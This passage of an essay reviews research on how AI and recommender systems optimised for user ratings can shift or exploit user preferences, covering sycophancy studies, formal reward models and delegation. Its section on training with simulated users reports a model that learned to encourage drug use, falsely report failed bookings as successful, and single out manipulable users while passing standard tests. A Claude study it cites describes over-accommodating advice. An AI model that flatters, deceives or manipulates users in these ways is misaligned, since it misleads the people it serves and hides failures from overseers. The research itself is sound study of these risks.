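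A low-effort way to signal disinterest makes this easier. Suppose the platform adds a button that takes a little effort to press and reduces the listener's value by 1 unit, and the singer's songs hold the listener twice as long as calm ones. The required horizon in the first case then falls from 5 to 3.5, because the listener can accept some of the singer's songs and still signal what they want.

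The burden is heaviest when the two options are almost equally good, which is also when the listener loses least by giving in. This is less reassuring for the family with the home assistant, because impatience is not their only problem. Shirali assumes that users know what each option is worth to them, and the family does not. They could plan ten years ahead and still steer towards the wrong thing. The paper is also purely theoretical and assumes an algorithm that already knows how each type of user behaves, so its horizons show what affects the burden but not how heavy it is on any real platform.

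### What Twitter users said about their own timelines

In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023), Milli, Carroll and colleagues compared behaviour with stated preferences on a working platform. In February 2023 they recruited 806 Twitter users in the United States. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets Twitter's engagement-based ranking would have shown each person, and the researchers fetched the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then saw both sets in random order. For every tweet, they judged the author's emotions and their own, and said whether they wanted to see tweets like it. For political tweets, they also judged how partisan the tweet was, whether it expressed hostility to the other side, and how it made them feel about each side.

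Milli and colleagues registered their main hypotheses and analysis in advance. The table gives the effect of engagement ranking relative to the chronological timeline, in standard deviations (a measure of how much answers varied across the chronological tweets).

| Outcome | Effect of engagement ranking |
|---|---|
| Anger in the tweet | +0.47 |
| Anger in the tweet, political tweets only | +0.75 |
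| Partisanship | +0.24 |
| Hostility towards the reader's political opponents | +0.24 |
| Reader's own anger | +0.27 |
| Reader's own happiness | +0.12 |
| Reader's view of political opponents | −0.17 |
| Reader's view of their own side | +0.08 |
| Reader wants such tweets | +0.06 |
| Reader wants such tweets, political tweets only | −0.18 |

Overall, users in the audit slightly preferred the tweets that the engagement ranking picked for them. But the political tweets it picked were angrier, and users said they wanted them less, even though Twitter's own experiments had found that the ranking made people spend more time on the platform.

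Milli and colleagues then simulated the obvious remedy, ranking tweets by what people said they wanted. They scored each of a person's roughly twenty tweets as 1 if the person wanted more like it, 0 if indifferent and −1 if not, and built a new timeline from the top ten, breaking ties at random. This timeline contained less anger, sadness, anxiety, partisanship and hostility, and more happiness, than the one ranked by engagement.

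Most of the political improvement, however, came from showing readers fewer tweets from the other side. The new timeline had less hostility towards the reader's own side, but hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. Readers' feelings about either side did not differ significantly from those under engagement ranking.

The participants had judged tweets one at a time, and the survey did not cover the timeline as a whole. Someone can reject every unpleasant tweet from the opposing party without wanting a timeline in which that party barely appears. Small changes to the rule might help. When the researchers broke ties in favour of tweets without hostility towards the other side, they greatly reduced that hostility and avoided the extra exposure to the reader's own side.

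The simulation used only about twenty tweets per person, half of them supplied by engagement ranking. Civil tweets from political opponents may have been scarce in that pool, and a platform could search a much larger one. The pattern may also be specific to politics. Milli and colleagues contrast it with work by Agan and colleagues on Facebook, where ranking by stated preference reduced people's exposure to their own racial or religious group.

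The audit's larger limitation is that participants answered straight after reading each tweet. It therefore measured stated preferences and cannot show what the same people would endorse after six months with either timeline. Other evidence on lasting effects is mixed at best. Milli and colleagues cite experiments by Guess and colleagues (2023) that changed the ranking on Facebook and Instagram for up to three months and found no significant effect on how people felt about political opponents. Those experiments could not detect a slower effect, in which writers learn which posts the ranking promotes and write more of them.

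### High marks for flattery

People who ask a chatbot about a quarrel can rate the answer at once, but they find out only later, if at all, whether the advice was good. Training on such ratings can make a model flatter users or agree with them too readily, a tendency researchers call "sycophancy". This happened with an overly flattering ChatGPT update that OpenAI withdrew in 2025.

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined being in a dispute in which Reddit users had judged them to be at fault, then read a reply that either endorsed or criticised what they had done. In the third, 800 people had an eight-turn conversation with a chatbot about a quarrel from their own lives, and the chatbot either endorsed or criticised their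 actions.

After the live chat, people who had received endorsement rated themselves about 25% more "in the right" than those who had received criticism, and were about 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The effects were larger in the imagined disputes, at 43% to 62% for feeling in the right and 21% to 28% for willingness to repair the relationship. When participants wrote to the other person in the dispute, half of those who had received flattering replies apologised or admitted fault, compared with three-quarters of those who had received critical ones. Yet people rated the flattering replies roughly 9% to 15% higher for quality and said they were more likely to come back. Some described the flattering chatbot as objective or fair. Telling participants that a reply came from an AI system lowered their opinion of the reply but did not weaken its influence.

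Every reply in these experiments either approved or disapproved, so the results can't show whether flattery made people less conciliatory than they would have been anyway or criticism made them more so. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral condition, and explain that participants often took "neutral" replies as approval.

In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) followed 1,364 participants for three weeks. Participants either used no chatbot or discussed personal matters every other day with a flattering, challenging or neutral one. The neutral chatbot offered several perspectives without taking sides. By the end, those with the flattering chatbot reported lower satisfaction with their real-world social interactions than those with the neutral one, at 5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale.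 They spent as much time with other people as before, but the gap between how well they felt people understood them and how well they felt the chatbot did had narrowed.

Ratings would not capture this second-order effect, because participants consistently found the flattering conversations more helpful and felt better after them. The effect is also small, and the researchers had registered the satisfaction measure as exploratory, so the finding needs repeating. In an additional study with 1,099 people, a single flattering conversation did not make participants blame the other person more, or consider that person's perspective less, than a neutral one did. This suggests that some of the difference Cheng and colleagues found may have come from the criticism, although the two teams measured different outcomes.

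Ibrahim and colleagues also found that people's stated preferences conflicted. Participants who considered this in advance said that emotional support mattered much more from someone close to them than from an AI system. But when 500 people briefly tried all three chatbots without labels, 54.6% chose to continue with the flattering one, mostly because it seemed to understand them best and was easiest to talk to.

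Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, cite an international survey in which people mentioned truthfulness more often than any other value they wanted from AI. Naveed and Fain then gave about 400 participants one of four versions of a chatbot, to discuss policy or get feedback on emails they had written. One version was instructed to put accuracy before agreement. When a simulated user pushed back on its answers in a standard test, it was right 81.9% of the time, compared with 59.6% for the ordinary version and 8.7% for the most flattering. Yet participants found the accurate version less respectful and less satisfying than any of the others. The quality of their emails and how often they changed their opinions were about the same across versions, so the misleading ratings did no measurable harm in these tasks.

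The two deliberately flattering versions, however, scored no higher than the ordinary one. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) reports a stronger result from an experiment with 1,500 participants and 30 kinds of decision, such as dividing money, forecasting share prices and updating beliefs. Participants found the ordinary chatbot more useful and more enjoyable than one instructed to flatter more. The two studies suggest that users rate a chatbot lower if it flatters less than they are used to, but not higher if it flatters more. If so, training on ratings would stop increasing flattery at some level, though people might not choose that level on reflection.

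Conlon and Schwardmann's main finding is that an ordinary chatbot, though sycophantic, moved people away from their initial leanings by 0.22 standard deviations on average. Participants stated which way they were leaning, then made a decision either with or without talking to a chatbot first. The ordinary chatbot was 29 percentage points more likely to raise a given argument if it supported the person's leaning, yet it also made people somewhat more accurate on tasks with a correct answer. Of 249 researchers who predicted the outcome, 82.3% had expected the opposite. The chatbot probably helped because even its flattering answers contained considerations people had overlooked. More flattery weakened the benefit, and the most flattering chatbot had no detectable effect in either direction compared with no chatbot.

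These results are compatible with Cheng and colleagues' findings because the comparisons differ. A flattering adviser can be worse than a critical one and still better than none. The subject matter may also matter, since dividing money in an experiment seldom threatens a person's sense of having behaved well, whereas a quarrel with a sister does.

Whether people notice flattery seems to depend on what they are asked. In *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025), novices working on a technical problem mostly did not connect flattery with their chatbot's behaviour, and many attributed differences in its answers to their own prompting skill. One participant marked a less flattering chatbot as unreliable because its diagnosis contradicted their own mistaken theory. But participants who filled in *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), a questionnaire that asks directly about behaviours such as uncritical agreement,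 separated highly flattering chatbots from less flattering ones by 2.3 standard deviations, a very large difference. Asking "was this helpful?" may therefore miss information that people could have given.

Few studies ask people to judge flattery after living with its results. The closest evidence comes from *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026), which analysed users' posts about ChatGPT. Some users lost motivation and began to doubt their work after discovering that their confidence in it had rested on flattery. They had presumably welcomed the praise when they received it. Others were grateful for the support and had no regrets. The posts show that both reactions occur, but not how common either is, because people who post about a chatbot are not a random sample of users.

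### Taking people at their word

Designers should not disregard what people say they want and build for what they will endorse later, because they would be guessing at that later endorsement. A stated preference is at least the person's own, and they can take it back. Overriding someone's choice for their own good is paternalism, and it is a bad habit for a company that also profits from the choice it substitutes.

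Designers also know too little about which wants a particular person will later endorse. Kleinberg and colleagues note that some people can't stop eating nuts while others have no trouble with them, and people differ in the same way over videos, praise and evenings in the kitchen. Someone who asks a chatbot for comfort after a funeral may want exactly that, and an assistant that insisted on balance would be both wrong about them and unkind. Experts can misjudge people too. In Conlon and Schwardmann's survey, most specialists wrongly expected ordinary people to let a flattering chatbot push them further in the direction they already leaned.

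A further argument, which doesn't depend on who predicts better, is that running one's own life includes making one's own mistakes. A family that gives up cooking, regrets it and starts again has lost something, but it has also decided for itself. An assistant that predicted the regret and quietly kept the family cooking would have taken that decision from them, even if the prediction was right.

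These are good reasons not to overrule people, but they help less in deciding which of a person's statements to follow. Someone who says they want the truth from a chatbot and then gives an honest answer a low rating has stated two preferences, and a developer who trains only on the ratings has chosen to follow the second. Following the general instruction instead is not obviously paternalistic, particularly if the person can see and change it, but it may still be the wrong choice because a considered rule may not fit the occasion.

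Respect for a user's judgement also extends only to decisions that are the user's to make. In Cheng and colleagues' live chats, the friend or relative on the other side of the quarrel gave no rating, although they would be the one to go without an apology. When one parent tells the home assistant to take over dinner, the younger child who would have learned to cook also has a stake in the decision.

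Waiting to see what people say later does not fully avoid these problems. If the family says after a year that it is glad it no longer cooks, it may have learned that the evenings mattered less than it thought, or it may have lost the skill and desire for them because of the assistant.

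## How a system can change the preferences it is meant to serve

Suppose the company behind the home assistant retrains it every month on the family's honest Sunday ratings. In the first month the assistant takes over dinner, and the parents give it 5 out of 7 because they rather miss the old evenings. By the sixth month they are used to sitting down to a finished meal and see chopping onions as a chore, so they give the same dinners a 7. The company sees satisfaction rise, the training process counts the rise as success, and the next version takes over breakfast as well.

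The change in taste may be an accident, in which case the ratings overstate how well the assistant serves what the family originally wanted. But training can also encourage such changes, even if nobody plans it. Developers who train a system on months of ratings reinforce whatever behaviour raised the total, and some behaviour raises it by making people easier to please.

### When changing a taste pays

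Suppose an evening with a documentary is worth 6 to the woman who told her streaming service that she wants documentaries, and an evening with the crime serial is worth 2. After five evenings of the serial, her taste changes permanently, so that the serial is worth 9 to her and a documentary 3. The service is planning thirty evenings and compares showing her only documentaries with showing her only the serial.

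| Taste used to score the evenings | Only documentaries | Only the serial |
|---|---|---|
| Her taste at the start | 180 | 60 |
| Her taste on each evening | 180 | 235 |
| Her taste at the end | 180 | 270 |

If she watches only documentaries, her taste never changes, so the total is 180 under either scoring method. The serial earns 10 points over the first five evenings instead of 30, but each later evening earns 9 instead of 6. A service that adds up her satisfaction evening by evening therefore scores higher by changing her taste than by serving it, provided it plans at least twelve evenings ahead. Judged by her original taste, the serial gives her a third of the satisfaction she would have had from documentaries.

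Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, give a formal account of this problem. They start from the Markov decision process, a standard model in which a system repeatedly observes the state of the world s, takes an action a, and receives a reward that depends on the result s′. To this they add θ, the person's cognitive state, which covers preferences, beliefs, moods and anything else that affects how the person judges what happens. An action can now change the person as well as the world:

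chance of the next world and person: T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a)

value of the step, as judged by a person in state θ: R_θ(s, a, s′)

In this model, a system influences someone if their preferences, θ, evolve differently from how they would have evolved had the system done nothing. An objective creates an incentive to influence if every policy that maximises it influences the person. Including θ in the description of the world doesn't determine which θ should be used to evaluate outcomes, since an evening with the serial is still worth 2 to the woman under one θ and 9 under another.

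Carroll and colleagues study cases where a person has two possible tastes and can change from the first to the second but not back. They prove that scoring each step by the person's current taste will reward influence over a long enough period if the changed person is, on average, more satisfied than the unchanged one could be. Planning less far ahead removes that incentive but can create others. A service that considered only tonight would choose the documentary, because 6 is more than 2, but it would also choose clickbait, which gets a click now and loses the viewer's trust later. YouTube explored planning further ahead partly to avoid clickbait.

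### Earlier, current or later self

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives, which differ mainly in whose judgement they use.

| Objective | Whose judgement scores each step | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person as they are at that step | Rewards making people easier to please |
| Final reward | The person at the end | Ignores all earlier objections |
| Initial reward | The person at the start | Locks in early preferences, yet can still change people |
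| Natural shifts reward | The person as they would have become without the system | Gives up on improving that natural course, and can still change people |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each step, but preferences must evolve as they would have without the system | Often permits little except doing nothing |
| Myopic reward | The person now, looking one step ahead | Makes the system less capable, and some influence pays at once |
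| Privileged reward | One version of the person whom the designer considers right | The designer has to choose, and the system can still move people away from that version |
| ParetoUD | Every version the person could become, none of whom may do worse than without the system | Often permits only doing nothing |

Several of these roughly resemble methods already in use. Recommender systems that maximise engagement over time come closest to real-time reward. The usual way of training language models on human comparisons resembles final reward, because people judge an answer after reading it, when it may already have flattered or misled them.

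Optimising for a person's initial preferences can serve them badly, although it looks like the safest choice because the system apparently gains nothing by changing those preferences later. Carroll and colleagues give two cases against it. In the first, Charlie starts using a therapy chatbot while he still approves of his unhealthy patterns of thought. A chatbot that optimises for those early preferences would encourage the patterns even if he would otherwise have come to question them. In the second, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he will dislike the life if he becomes one. His initial preferences favour pushing him into poetry and keeping him there, even though he loses 10 points per step under the preferences he has as a poet.

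Carroll and colleagues' own proposal is ParetoUD, where "UD" stands for "unambiguous desirability". It allows a system to change people only if every version of the person prefers the result to having no system. Among the policies that meet this condition, the system must follow one that no other policy improves on for every version. In many settings, only doing nothing meets the condition, and Carroll and colleagues suggest that designers should then reconsider whether to build the system.

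How strict the rule is depends on the baseline. If the woman would have watched thirty documentaries without the service, even one evening of the serial makes her original self worse off, so the service can only give her what she already had. If she would have watched nothing, which is worth zero to either version of her, the rule allows thirty evenings of the serial because her original self gets 60. In that case, the service may change her taste.

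The analysis assumes that the designer knows exactly how each version of a person would judge everything and how every action would change the person. No designer knows this much, but the assumption makes the negative result stronger, because even full knowledge would not determine which version the system should serve. Carroll and colleagues remain cautiously optimistic because people manage to help one another acceptably without a theory that settles this question.

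### Training on simulated users

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested what a language model learns if developers train it directly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. They used Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that had already gone through safety training, and had other language models play the users. In each round, the model talked to simulated users, and the researchers then trained it towards the behaviour that had earned especially good ratings and away from the behaviour that had earned especially bad ones. The conversations began from 128,000 different prompts in four settings:

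- In therapy conversations, users wanted approval for harmful behaviour such as drug use. The model learned to encourage them.
- In booking conversations, the booking tool failed where the user could not see it. The model learned to say that the booking had gone through, or to talk the user out of the trip.
- In advice conversations, users were unsure whether to try something harmful for the first time, such as smoking. The model learned to leave out the risks, which made users much more likely to go ahead.
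- In political conversations, the model learned to agree strongly with users, however extreme their views.

These behaviours appeared within a few rounds. The advice setting most resembles the loop in the family's case, because simulated users who took the harmful step enjoyed it and then tended to rate the rest of the conversation higher. Williams and colleagues concede that this part of the set-up was unrealistic.

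Most people seeking help with a drug problem would not reward a chatbot for encouraging it, so the researchers also made most of the therapy users sensible. Even when only 2% were open to manipulation, the model learned to recognise them from their background descriptions, encouraged their harmful behaviour, and gave everyone else appropriate advice. Standard tests for flattery and toxicity showed no difference between this model and the original, and a developer who looked only at average scores would have missed the problem.

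Two remedies had mixed results. Adding ordinary safety data did little to reduce the harm in the therapy setting, even when it made up 75% of the training data, but it improved the model's scores on the standard tests. The researchers also had a second language model remove harmful conversations before training. This often helped, but in the booking setting the model stopped lying and learned to discourage people from booking, which is harder to detect. When the researchers let a therapy-trained model reason in a hidden scratchpad, it nearly always justified its harmful advice by appealing to the user's well-being. Such written reasoning may not reflect how a model reaches its answer.

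The experiment shows that this kind of training can produce targeted manipulation, but not how often this happens in products. Every user was simulated, and the researchers chose settings where they expected trouble. They found similar effects in Google's Gemma-2 models of up to 27 billion parameters, which are also old and small by current standards. They also cite a study from the same year by Wen and colleagues, in which models trained on human judgements learned to mislead real annotators about factual and coding questions. The ChatGPT update that OpenAI withdrew in 2025 was a milder case of the same problem. Developers now often supplement human feedback with training data written to fit a published set of principles, but human feedback remains central.

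### Real conversations with Claude

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) is the largest study of real use so far. It analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. Anthropic employed two of the four researchers. To protect privacy, they had language models classify the conversations and summarise groups of them, so no researcher read an individual user's chats. On a test set, more than 95% of the main classifier's ratings fell within one step of a human's on a four-step scale.

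Sharma and colleagues call people "situationally disempowered" to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgements are not authentically their own, or their actions conflict with their values. A single transcript seldom reveals someone's values, so the researchers mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. For beliefs, they looked for conversations that could distort a person's view of reality, for example by confirming a delusion. For values, they looked for people who handed their moral judgements to Claude, and for actions, people who handed over decisions or personal messages. They also looked for signs of actual harm, such as expressions of regret.

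The frequencies in this table come from the December conversations. For the severe rates, the table uses the figures in Anthropic's summary of the study. The ratings come from a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users rated thumbs up or down between late 2024 and late 2025.

| | Beliefs | Value judgements | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe potential | 1 in 1,300 | 1 in 2,100 | 1 in 6,000 |
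| Signs of actual harm | 1 in 2,100 | None found | 1 in 5,600 |
| Thumbs-up rate, moderate or severe potential | Above average | Above average | Above average |
| Thumbs-up rate, signs of actual harm | Above average | Below average | Below average |

Severe cases are rare, but a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential to distort beliefs. Personal topics carry far more risk. Around 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind (Anthropic's summary gives about 9.5%), compared with less than 1% of those about software. Claude more often agreed emphatically with what a person already believed, or confidently told them what somebody else was thinking, than invented falsehoods, which it seldom did.

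People generally asked for the answers Claude gave them, such as whether they were in the wrong or what to text back, and they rarely objected. In some cases Claude wrote a person's romantic messages word for word over dozens of exchanges and said when to send them. Some people who had sent such messages came back and said "it wasn't me" or that they should have trusted their intuition.

The last row of the table is the most relevant to training. People who regretted an action or a judgement gave low ratings, so feedback does give some warning of harm. But people who had adopted a false belief and acted on it still rated their conversations highly. They gave these ratings after the conversations had helped to change them, so a developer who trained on the ratings would reward that change.

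It is less clear whether ordinary training does this. Sharma and colleagues wrote 360 artificial prompts that invited disempowering answers. For each prompt, they had a preference model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers choose the best of up to 32 answers from Claude Sonnet 4.5, a method called best-of-n sampling. Choosing from more answers did not substantially change the share of disempowering ones. Unlike the simulated users, the preference model did not favour disempowering answers, but it did not reliably select against them either. The grader used to identify disempowering answers also sometimes classified answers differently for no apparent reason.

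The study does not show that Claude changed anyone's values. Sharma and colleagues examined each conversation in isolation, and a thumbs up applied to the whole conversation, so nobody knows how the same person would have rated a less accommodating one. The reported rates of actual harm are probably underestimates, since they leave out people who never noticed a problem or never mentioned it to Claude. Among rated conversations, moderate or severe potential for harm became more common over the year, but the researchers could not tell whether this was due to the models, a change in who left feedback, or people growing more comfortable confiding in Claude.

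### Predicting a shift, ignoring it or governing it

Before releasing a system, a designer can try to forecast how it will change its users. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, proposed training a model on records of what a service showed people and what they chose. The model estimates a person's preferences after each choice. The designer then simulates the new recommender by having it offer items, using the model to predict the person's choice, updating the estimated preferences, and repeating the process.

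The designer also needs to decide which shifts are acceptable. Carroll and colleagues suggest listing some "safe shifts" and measuring the distance from them. One candidate is no change at all. Another is the way preferences would drift if a recommender picked items at random, as a rough stand-in for having no recommender. The distance is

D = sum over time of (value of the chosen items to the changed person − value of the same items to the person under safe shifts)

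On each of 25 evenings, the woman in the streaming example values the serial at 9, but she would have valued it at 2 if her preferences had not changed. D is therefore 25 × (9 − 2) = 175. If the service subtracts even a third of D from the serial's score, that score drops from 235 to about 177, which is lower than the documentaries' score.

Carroll and colleagues tested the method only on simulated users. The learned model predicted preference shifts almost as well as the true rules of the simulation did. On their measure, a recommender trained for long-term engagement scored 35% worse than one that planned a single step ahead, which scored 40% worse than one with the penalty. With real users, the designer would have to assume how preferences lead to choices, and the model would have to predict reactions to a recommender that nobody has used. The penalty also applies to any change missing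 from the safe list, including good changes.

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt propose another option in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (2022), which is to let people change but give the system no credit for it. The designer draws a causal diagram. One path runs from the service's choice directly to the woman's enjoyment of the evening. Another runs from the choice to her taste, which the paper would call a "delicate state", and then to her enjoyment of later evenings. A path-specific objective counts only effects along permitted paths, in this case the first. The designer calculates these effects by simulating what the action would achieve if her taste developed as it would have under a default action. Each evening of the serial then scores 2, even after she has come to love it, so the service gains nothing by changing her taste.

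This removes the incentive to change her taste, but her taste can still change. If the documentaries she enjoys most also make her anxious and withdrawn, the service will keep recommending them. Carroll and colleagues (2024) class this approach with the natural shifts reward, which could still push Derek into poetry. The designer also needs a causal model good enough to separate the two paths, and separating them will be difficult if people learn to like something by enjoying it.

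*Constructive Alignment* argues that designers should accept that they influence preferences and govern that influence openly. It divides preferences into layers, from momentary wants through practical goals and a sense of identity to lasting values, and treats alignment as steering how these develop over time. Changes should be coherent, endorsed on reflection, grounded in accurate beliefs and protected against manipulation, and they should leave people better able to act when the future is uncertain. The proposal recognises that some changes are worth encouraging, a point the other two approaches mostly avoid. But its conditions can conflict. For example, accurate information may overturn values a person has held coherently for years, and somebody then has to decide which condition takes priority.

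### Help that changes people

Changing people's preferences is not wrong in itself, because most worthwhile help does it to some degree. A good piano teacher changes how a pupil hears music, and therapy, friendship and good novels also change what people want. In a 2024 paper, Carroll and colleagues make the same point about tutoring systems and therapy chatbots, whose main value may lie in their influence on users.

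We cannot tell from the numbers alone which changes are good. Suppose the streaming service had shown the woman string quartets instead of a crime serial. She would still get 2 from each of the first five evenings and 9 from each one after that, but many people would say the service had done her a favour. Carroll and colleagues found that retelling their own examples in this way could reverse people's intuitions, and concluded that it may be impossible to identify the right objective from the formal structure of a case. If so, whether a change is legitimate must depend on facts that the model leaves out.

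Approval after a change is a weak test because the process that caused the change can also produce the approval, as it did for the people who rated their false beliefs highly. Approval beforehand is better evidence, and the woman could have asked the service to teach her to enjoy quartets. But people change their minds about such requests. Carroll and colleagues describe Alice, who tells her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food and later asks it to forget that and order her some. If the assistant follows the first instruction, it treats her later wish as a lapse, but if it follows the second, she has no way to bind herself. Requiring approval in advance would also rule out changes that nobody could have known to ask for, including many of the best ones.

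Other tests depend on how the change came about. Medical ethics distinguishes choices patients make autonomously from those that arise from coercion or illness. *Constructive Alignment* points out that schools and public health campaigns shape preferences on purpose, and that people accept this where addiction or misinformation had distorted the earlier preference. Sharma and colleagues are warier because they regard values as something each person has to discover. A system that replaces a user's judgement with its own therefore risks disempowering the user, even if it is well intended. They don't object to deference as such, and note that adults sometimes choose to defer to others.

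Tests of process have a practical advantage because a designer can check whether a system lied, flattered or hid a failed booking without first deciding which version of a person is right. Nearly everything the simulated users rewarded would fail these tests. But the tests are much less useful in the family's case, because nobody deceived or pressured the family while their tastes changed. The company could have told the family beforehand that this might happen, which would have made their consent better informed, but they might well have agreed anyway and changed in the same way.

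## How activities people value get removed

The family stopped cooking because their home assistant's objective scored the evening's results, such as a meal, some rest or a free Saturday later on, and counted the chopping, tasting and arguing only as time spent. A company that checked the assistant for lies, flattery and pressure would find none.

### An hour of doing counts as a cost

Suppose a task takes t hours. Delegating it improves the result by q, and each freed hour is worth a to the person. An hour of doing the task is worth e, apart from its result. Then

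true gain from delegating = q + a × t − e × t

gain that the objective records = q + a × t

The second line leaves out e, the experiential value. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues, 2026) uses this term in its study of everyday delegation.

Suppose dinner takes an hour to cook, the assistant's cooking is 1 point better than the family's, and an hour of rest is worth 4 points. The objective records a gain of 5 when the assistant takes over. If an hour of cooking together is worth 6 to the family, they lose 1 overall. In the other house, where one parent did nearly all the work, an hour of cooking might be worth −2, so that household gains 7 while the objective still records 5.

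Leaving out e therefore hides the relief of giving up a disliked task as well as the loss of an enjoyed one. An assistant that can take over only one job would choose an hour of cooking over forty minutes of cleaning the oven, because that frees more time, even if everybody hates cleaning the oven. Enjoyable activities that take a long time are especially at risk, and the theorem about omitted attributes explains why the assistant keeps cutting one back once it has started.

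Jacobs (2026) points out in *What is Work For?* that standard economic theory treats work purely as something people would rather do less of. In the paper's survey of 8,234 working-age adults in the UK, the US, Denmark and India, most workers said they would leave their job for a guaranteed income equal to their salary, but a fifth said they would stay even if the income were 120% of it. That share was much the same for low, middle and high earners.

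Some of those who refused may have doubted that the payments would last. The attachment also looks modest when Jacobs measures it in money. Workers who valued their job for its own sake asked for about two percentage points more of their salary than those who worked mainly for money, after adjustment for income, occupation and country. The gap rises to five or six points after accounting for people who refused every offer. Google DeepMind, where Jacobs works, supported the survey.

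### Offers that are each worth accepting

The family might object if the assistant proposed taking over every shared task at once, but the assistant is more likely to offer to take them over one at a time.

Suppose the family cooks, shops, drives to football practice and goes over homework together each week. The value of this shared time is 10 × √n, where n is the number of shared activities, so each additional activity adds less. Four activities are worth 20 and three are worth 17.3, so giving up one loses 2.7. If delegating any one of them frees time worth 4.5, each offer looks like a gain of 1.8 as long as the other three activities continue. Accepting all four offers frees time worth 18 but gives up shared time worth 20.

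If a company tested each feature separately, in homes that still shared every other activity, all four trials would succeed, but the combined product could still make families worse off. A family that accepted the offers one at a time could refuse the last one, since giving up its only remaining shared activity would mean a loss of 10, but it would have to know that this was the last one. If the grocery service, the car and the homework tutor come from different companies, nobody has the full list.

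Handing over an activity can also leave people worse off because they lose practice at it. Suppose a family values an evening of cooking at 6, and a finished dinner at 7 on the two evenings a week when everyone is exhausted and 5 on the other five. If the family hands over only the exhausted evenings, the value of its week rises from 42 to 44. But with less practice, cooking becomes slower and more frustrating, and its value might drop to 4.5 an evening. The finished dinner is then the better choice every night, and the week is worth 39, less than the original 42, even though the family chose the better option each evening.

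Some activities also need other people. Suppose five students meet on Wednesdays to work through problem sheets, and each values an evening in the group at 2 points for every other member who comes. Each student then gets an AI tutor at home. Ana, who has a long journey to the group, values an evening with the tutor at 9 points, Ben at 7, and the other three at 5 each.

| Members still coming | Value of an evening in the group | Who would rather stay at home |
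|---|---|---|
| 5 | 8 | Ana |
| 4 | 6 | Ben |
| 3 | 4 | All three |

The group's total value falls from 40 to 31, and only Ana is better off, by one point. A student who regrets the change can't undo it alone, because going back on Wednesday means sitting in an empty room. Such losses can happen without error or manipulation, even if every tutor understands its own student perfectly, but this example doesn't show how often real groups fall apart this way.

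*Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency*, an essay summarising a longer preprint, takes the worry much further. It defines agency as the ability to choose goals that serve one's well-being, free from domination and with the means to reach them. A system that follows people's intentions picks the action with the highest expected value given what they want. It may account for people valuing choice, but it weighs that against everything else they want, so it can trade choices away for goals that are easier to satisfy. People's wants also adapt to their surroundings, which makes the next trade easier. According to the essay, people could feel in control throughout, because the feeling of choosing is separate from the power to affect what happens.

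The essay supports this with a simulation. A human-like agent chooses among four actions that yield equal reward in the long run, while the value of each drifts at random. An AI system works out the best action at each moment and nudges the values with about 1/200 the force of the random drift. Within 10,000 steps, the agent effectively has one choice left. It also collects much more reward than it would have without the system.

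Weak pressure can apparently have a large effect if it always pushes in the same direction. But the narrowing happens largely because the simulation is designed so that the system's suggestions become more valuable and the agent gains nothing from variety. The agent is better off by the simulation's own measure, so the result is a loss only if we count a kind of value that the simulation leaves out.

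A commenter on the essay objected that people typically value having several good options, so a system that learned their values properly would protect those options. One reply was that agency needs priority and probably has to be protected outside the ordinary optimisation, or other goals will erode it. The family's case partly supports both views. A system that knew how much the family valued cooking would have left it alone, but this one learns from requests and ratings, which usually favour a ready dinner over an evening spent cooking. Protecting agency separately might not have saved the cooking either, because the family still has a kitchen it can use whenever it likes, so its options look intact until it has lost the skill.

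### What people want to keep, and what they want gone

Wheeler and colleagues surveyed 289 American adults who had used AI before. Each person considered nine tasks from a pool of 45, one from each of nine areas of life. They rated how much of each task they would want an AI system to do if it could do all of it, from 0 (none) to 4 (all). Travel had the highest average, at 2.40, and mental health and emotional support the lowest, at 1.51. Participants wanted to hand over the whole task in 15% of all answers and none of it in 16%.

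The survey also asked how worried people would be that life would become less exciting or fulfilling if an AI system could fully perform the task. People who worried more wanted automation slightly less, but trust in the AI system mattered far more. After adjustment for trust, expected savings, the area of life and the person's background, each step up the five-point worry scale was associated with a 0.077-point decrease in the wish to automate, or about 0.3 points between no worry and extreme worry. A single step up in trust was associated with a 0.47-point increase.

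Respondents judged imaginary systems, and 88% of them called themselves at least moderately knowledgeable about AI. The worry question also measures only the losses people foresee, and the family would have reported very little worry about cooking. Only 9.7% of respondents wanted no AI involvement in learning and skill development, the lowest share in the survey, even though lost practice could matter most there. Some respondents wanted a coach, and one asked for a language-learning system that would adapt to their level and track their progress.

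Evidence from work is useful because people rate tasks they already do. *Future of Work with AI Agents* (Shao, Zope and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 1,500 American workers in 104 occupations to build WORKBank, a database covering 844 tasks. Before rating how much they wanted an AI system to take over a task, workers considered how much they enjoyed it and whether they feared for their job. The average rating was still above the midpoint of the scale for 46.1% of tasks. Among ratings at or above the midpoint, the most common reason was to free time for high-value work, given in 69% of cases.

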